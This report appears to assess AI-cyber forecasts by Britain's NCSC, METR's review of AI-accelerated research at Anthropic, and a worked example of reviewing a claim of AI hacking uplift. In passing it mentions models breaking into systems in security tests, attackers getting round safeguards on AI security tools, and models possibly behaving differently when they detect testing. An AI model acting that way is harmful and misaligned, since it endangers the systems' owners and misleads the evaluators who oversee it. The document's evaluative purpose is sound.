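Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two sets of dated forecasts about AI and computer attacks. The NCSC is not an outside panel, and its job of defending against attacks gives it some reason to stress the danger. But it draws on secret intelligence, and its fixed probability scale makes its forecasts easier to score than most. On this scale, "unlikely" means about a 25% to 35% chance, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

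The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years, in January 2024. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The table gives the main dated judgements from both.

| Judgement | Made | Period | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2024 | two years | no published count; the NCSC reported a marked rise only from September 2026 |
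| More advanced uses of AI are unlikely | January 2024 | before 2025 | apparently correct |
| Attacks will highly likely grow through existing methods, not new ones | May 2025 | to 2027 | correct so far |
| AI will almost certainly help attackers exploit known weaknesses | May 2025 | by 2027 | correct |
| AI hacking tools will highly likely spread to more governments and criminals | May 2025 | to 2027 | correct |
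| There is only a remote chance that everyone will have AI for defence | May 2025 | by 2027 | correct so far |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely | May 2025 | to 2027 | open |

The main evidence is a statement the NCSC made on 24 November 2026, which Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security testers had built to check their clients' defences. The tools worked faster than people and cost little to run. But the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

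This closely matches what the agency had forecast 18 months earlier. It had also predicted that skilled criminals would try to bypass the safeguards on commercial AI tools for security testing. Attackers reportedly used one such framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC's 2024 forecast was less successful on timing. The two years it covered ended in January 2026, about eight months before the rise the NCSC later reported. AI may well have increased the number of attacks before then, for example by helping criminals write convincing emails. But nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI, so the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. JASON's Vietnam barrier was hard to judge for the same reason.

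The agency seems to have been slow to recognise even current changes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials had still not seen a matching rise, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September. Attacks could have risen markedly without matching the increase in fixes, so these statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that even a well-informed agency may need two months or more to recognise a change.

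In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a warning that held up better. The alliance said that AI would transform computer attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The reported rise began about three months later.

### Automated but not advanced

The judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as "advanced". The attacks of autumn 2026 were heavily automated. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tools looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some attacks put systems out of action, while others gave intruders a foothold that people or AI agents could use later. But the methods were familiar, and the tools were easy to detect.

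In summer 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during security tests, without a criminal directing them. Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

None of this clearly counts as an advanced attack, so the judgement stands for now. But software can repeat a simple attack thousands of times, so the judgement did not mean that the need for skilled people would keep the number of attacks down, although a reader in 2025 could easily have taken it that way.

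The NCSC's first assessment also assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and advised readers to keep that assumption under review. In 2025 the agency wrote that "technical surprise is likely". By December 2026 it was describing a change that had already happened, in a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Stating the assumption was good practice because readers could then tell when to stop relying on the forecast.

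The NCSC has made new forecasts that people can check later. In *Cyber chief* (2026), a November news release, it warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) contains projections to 2028.

### The direction and size of the errors

| Assessment | Direction of error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies, formal conclusion | none shown | |
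| National Academies, summary on designing any virus | underestimated AI, on the ordinary reading | overtaken within a year |
| Survey on the virology test | underestimated AI | more than 5 years too late |
| Trial planners, success with AI | overestimated | 7.8 times too high |
| 77 forecasters, success with AI | overestimated | 5.2 times too high |
| NCSC 2024, rise in attacks | possibly expected it too soon | about 8 months |
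| NCSC 2025, kinds of attack and spread of tools | none so far | |
| NCSC 2025, fully automated advanced attacks | open | |

The underestimates were about what a model could do by itself, such as proposing a genome or answering a question, while the large overestimates were about what beginners would achieve with a model's help. Computer attacks fall somewhere between, because software can carry out much of the attack itself. This may be why a forecast of gradual improvement in existing methods was fairly accurate for computer attacks.

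The pattern is plausible, but it rests on very few cases. The planners and the 77 forecasters were predicting the same trial, so their errors count as little more than one case. Part of their error also had nothing to do with AI, as the low success rates in the internet group show. The errors can't be averaged, because one is five years and another is a factor of five. For computer attacks, the NCSC both made the forecasts and supplied most of the evidence for judging them, and it has not published the number of attacks behind its "marked rise".

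The sample also leaves out reviews of individual models, such as METR's, and is weighted towards questions that could be tested quickly and safely. The estimates that matter most to governments are much harder to check. The chance of getting through ten years without a human-caused epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore barely help anyone decide which group of experts had been right.

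## How should a claim of dangerous AI capability be reviewed?

Some dangers are too rare or too serious to wait and see whether they are real, so officials have to judge claims about them partly by how well those claims were reviewed. In one of the most thorough reviews so far, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The concern is that, with this help, AI may be advancing faster than people can make it safe.

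### METR at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees and included about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included measures of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

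Most of the team agreed that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how much faster the score rose after October 2025 than before.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
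| With other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

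METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

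Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, tested whether the figures fit together. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treated a model's capability as the product of computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. She then assumed that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

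progress on methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised her estimate from nine to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Her estimate is close to the 12 times in the polls, but the match is only weak support, since different assumptions would give a different number and the staff voted with emoji.

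### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders have to rely on such rough checks because Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to tell readers when its findings depended on something they could not see, and published a table of what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

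In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers could see what was wrong with that argument and judge how much it mattered, whereas in November they could only decide whether to trust METR.

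METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. Cotra summarises the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. According to Brinsa, the public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

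METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Cotra reported that Anthropic said in an early November filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

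The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so a yes-or-no threshold was bound to cause arguments about wording. The company's full range would have been more useful to readers than "not yet". The policy also requires the company's best earlier period as the baseline, so METR's figure of about two would be lower if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025.

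### Benchmark scores and real work

METR's estimate also depends on how well benchmark scores predict useful work. Chan and Huamani reported METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond tasks that software can grade to messier ones that are harder to define. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated: models are starting to score too close to the top to show much further progress.

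A model can do very well on one kind of task and badly on another. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It solved some software problems that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered most.

One research task cannot represent all work, but it gives reviewers good reason not to infer from a benchmark score that a model can do a particular job, so they have to test the model on that job.

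### Who pays, who publishes and who can talk

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. One member of METR's Anthropic team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they expected.

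METR still depends on companies for access. Anthropic invited it in, but partway through the work dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. JASON faced a similar risk from its sponsors, but it could survive losing one because another part of the government wanted its advice. If Anthropic refuses METR access, no other company can supply the same data.

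The terms also differed between reviews. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes.

| METR's review in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days' use of the model | could edit it, with METR approving the final version |
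| Models acting against developers' wishes, October | the internal risk report | could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
| Acceleration of research, November | extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | could remove non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

Heavier redaction in November is unsurprising because METR had seen more secrets, but it was not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the text.

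Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A second team with such access could repeat METR's analysis on the secret data and publish only whether it agreed. In 1941, the Americans similarly checked the British calculation for the uranium bomb without making it public. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report.

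Evaluators also need the developer's employees to talk to them. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make major contributions to training new models without human help, evidence that benchmark scores do not provide.

Companies need rules about secrets, but employees who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. A written agreement could list the subjects employees may discuss and protect those who keep to it.

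Outside scrutiny may become more common, because the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan, but the plan itself may be bad. For now, audits will be most useful for factual questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and reported every result.

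### A review worked through

Suppose a newspaper claims in late 2026 that a new AI model lets people with no training break into a hospital's computers and lock its files. A panel could examine the claim in eight steps, most of them borrowed from good military reviews.

| Step | Military practice | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the actor and the mission requirement | judging a weapon by a stated job | a general model has many users and uses, so the panel may study the wrong ones |
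| 2. Measure present performance with strong elicitation | comparing the best result so far with what the job needs | a model's score shows only the minimum it can do |
| 3. Run a controlled uplift trial | repeating a disputed experiment | people vary far more than hafnium nuclei, and the model ages during the trial |
| 4. List the remaining obstacles | checking that all the parts would work together | one better model may remove several obstacles at once |
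| 5. Extrapolate with a range | estimating how long a performance gap will take to close | physics offers few limits, and trends can change within months |
| 6. Consider defenders' responses | considering countermeasures | thousands of separate defenders respond at different speeds |
| 7. Give a dated probability | naming a date | publishing a forecast can change what happens |
| 8. Say what would overturn the verdict and when to look again | tying further spending to test results | a new model can appear in any week |

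The panel first makes the claim precise. The actor is an adult with no security training who works alone for four weeks and can spend $1,000. The target is a small hospital that keeps its software up to date. Before any testing, the panel decides that the claim will count as true if at least 5% of such attempts on real hospitals would succeed, so that nobody can change the figure to suit the result.

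Security specialists then build 40 copies of hospital networks and let the model attack them with its safety filters off. With a simple instruction, the model takes over two. After the specialists spend several weeks improving its instructions and tools, it takes over 12, or 30%. A panel that stopped after the first attempt would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of six.

Even if the model had taken over none of the 40 copies, the result would not have been very reassuring, because the model's true success rate with those tools could still have been as high as 7%, and better tools might have raised it further. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on that model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes such abilities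 as "getting harder to measure". Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment.

For the uplift trial, the panel recruits 400 people without security training, gives them all internet access, and gives a randomly chosen half the model as well. The staff who check the results do not know who had the model. Six of the 200 people with only the internet succeed (3%), and 20 of the 200 who also have the model do (10%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 12. With 77 people in each group, about the size of the 2025 laboratory trial, the same percentages would have given a range from slightly below zero to about 15, so the panel could not have ruled out that the model made no difference.

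The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. The filters were off, and nobody was defending the copies. The panel estimates that half of the untrained attackers could get round the filters and that the rest would do no better than people with only the internet. It also estimates that hospital staff would stop 60% of the attacks that worked on undefended copies, which leaves 40%:

success with the model = (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3%) × 0.4 = 2.6%

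success without it = 3% × 0.4 = 1.2%

The newspaper's claim is therefore not yet true by the panel's definition, but the model more than doubles an untrained attacker's chances. The panel should put both findings in its summary, because readers could mistake either one for the whole answer. The estimates for filters and hospital staff are the weakest numbers in the calculation, so the panel should test them separately if it can. If an equally good model were released without filters, the success rate would rise from 2.6% to 4%.

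To reach 5% with the filters still in place, the success rate in the trial would have to rise from 10% to 22%. The panel tests last year's best model on the same 40 copies and finds that it takes control of six, half as many as the new model. If the success rate of untrained people also doubles every year, it will reach 22% in about 14 months. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and people's success rate may rise more slowly than that of the model they are using.

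| Assumption about the trial's success rate | Time to reach 22% |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 7 months |
| Doubles every year | 14 months |
| Doubles every 2 years | 27 months |
| Rises by 5 percentage points a year | 29 months |

The second and fourth rows both fit a rise from 5% to 10% over the past year, yet one row gives twice as much time as the other. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, has compared several possible trends for AI progress in general, from a constant rate to exponential growth. The panel should also compare several trends and publish the whole range of results, which here is 7 to 29 months.

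Hospitals will respond in the meantime. Suppose half of them improve their monitoring and stop 75% of the attacks instead of 60%. When the trial rate reaches 22%, attacks on those hospitals would succeed about 3% of the time, and attacks on the others 5% of the time. The average would be about 4%, below the panel's threshold. But attackers who can tell the two groups apart will choose the weaker hospitals, so the average would understate how often attacks succeed.

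The panel now has to give a probability. It forecasts a 40% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least 22% of untrained people using the best public model will succeed in a repeat of the trial. The panel chose the trial result because nobody counts failed attacks on real hospitals, so nobody could check the real success rate. Using the trial also keeps the panel's score from being misleading if hospitals improve their defences because the report frightened them. One forecast cannot show whether 40% was the right figure, but if the panel makes 20 forecasts at 40%, about eight should come true.

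Finally, the panel lists what would change its estimate. It would raise the estimate if a model took control of half of the copies, if developers released an equally capable model that anyone could run without filters, or if police confirmed that an untrained person had used AI to break into a well-maintained hospital network. It would lower the estimate if a second team repeated the trial and found no benefit. The fastest trend reaches the threshold in seven months, so the panel should revisit the estimate within six months, whatever happens. Testing on the copies is cheap enough to do as soon as each new model appears, and the full trial can wait until one of those test results changes sharply.

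### What a review costs

A review like this could easily take six months, including recruitment, and by then developers would probably have released a better model. The panel can save time by keeping the network copies and a list of volunteers ready, and by publishing a provisional verdict after the second step. The panel should also begin before a model's release if the developer allows it, because employees may have been using the model for months by the time it is released.

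Publishing everything would help attackers, because the specialists' instructions show how to get the best performance out of the model and the list of obstacles shows what to work on next. The panel can publish its definitions, success rates and probability, and give the rest to a second team and the government. Deciding what to withhold is harder when a company has its own reasons for secrecy. Anthropic said it made redactions because the details could help other developers go faster, which is both a safety concern and a competitive one. Readers cannot tell which concern mattered more for any particular redaction, so someone other than the company should have the final say.

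The two kinds of mistake also do unequal harm. When a panel wrongly endorsed a weapon, the government usually lost money. When a panel wrongly dismisses a dangerous AI capability, people who never had a say in the matter may be hurt. A simple rule for officials is to act when

probability of the danger > cost of acting ÷ harm avoided

Suppose delaying the model until hospitals are better defended would cost $100 million and, if the danger is real, prevent $2 billion of damage. Officials should then delay it if the danger has more than a 5% chance of being real. The panel's estimate of 40% is far above that, and even a danger the panel called "very unlikely" might justify a delay.

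But officials who act whenever the probability is 10% will be acting on a false alarm nine times out of ten. Each false alarm deprives people of a useful product, including hospitals that could have used the model to find their own weaknesses, and makes the next warning harder to believe. The rule also depends on the delay working. If a rival is about to release a similar model, delaying this one might prevent only a tenth of the damage, or $200 million. The probability would then have to be above 50% to justify the delay, so the same 40% forecast would no longer be enough.
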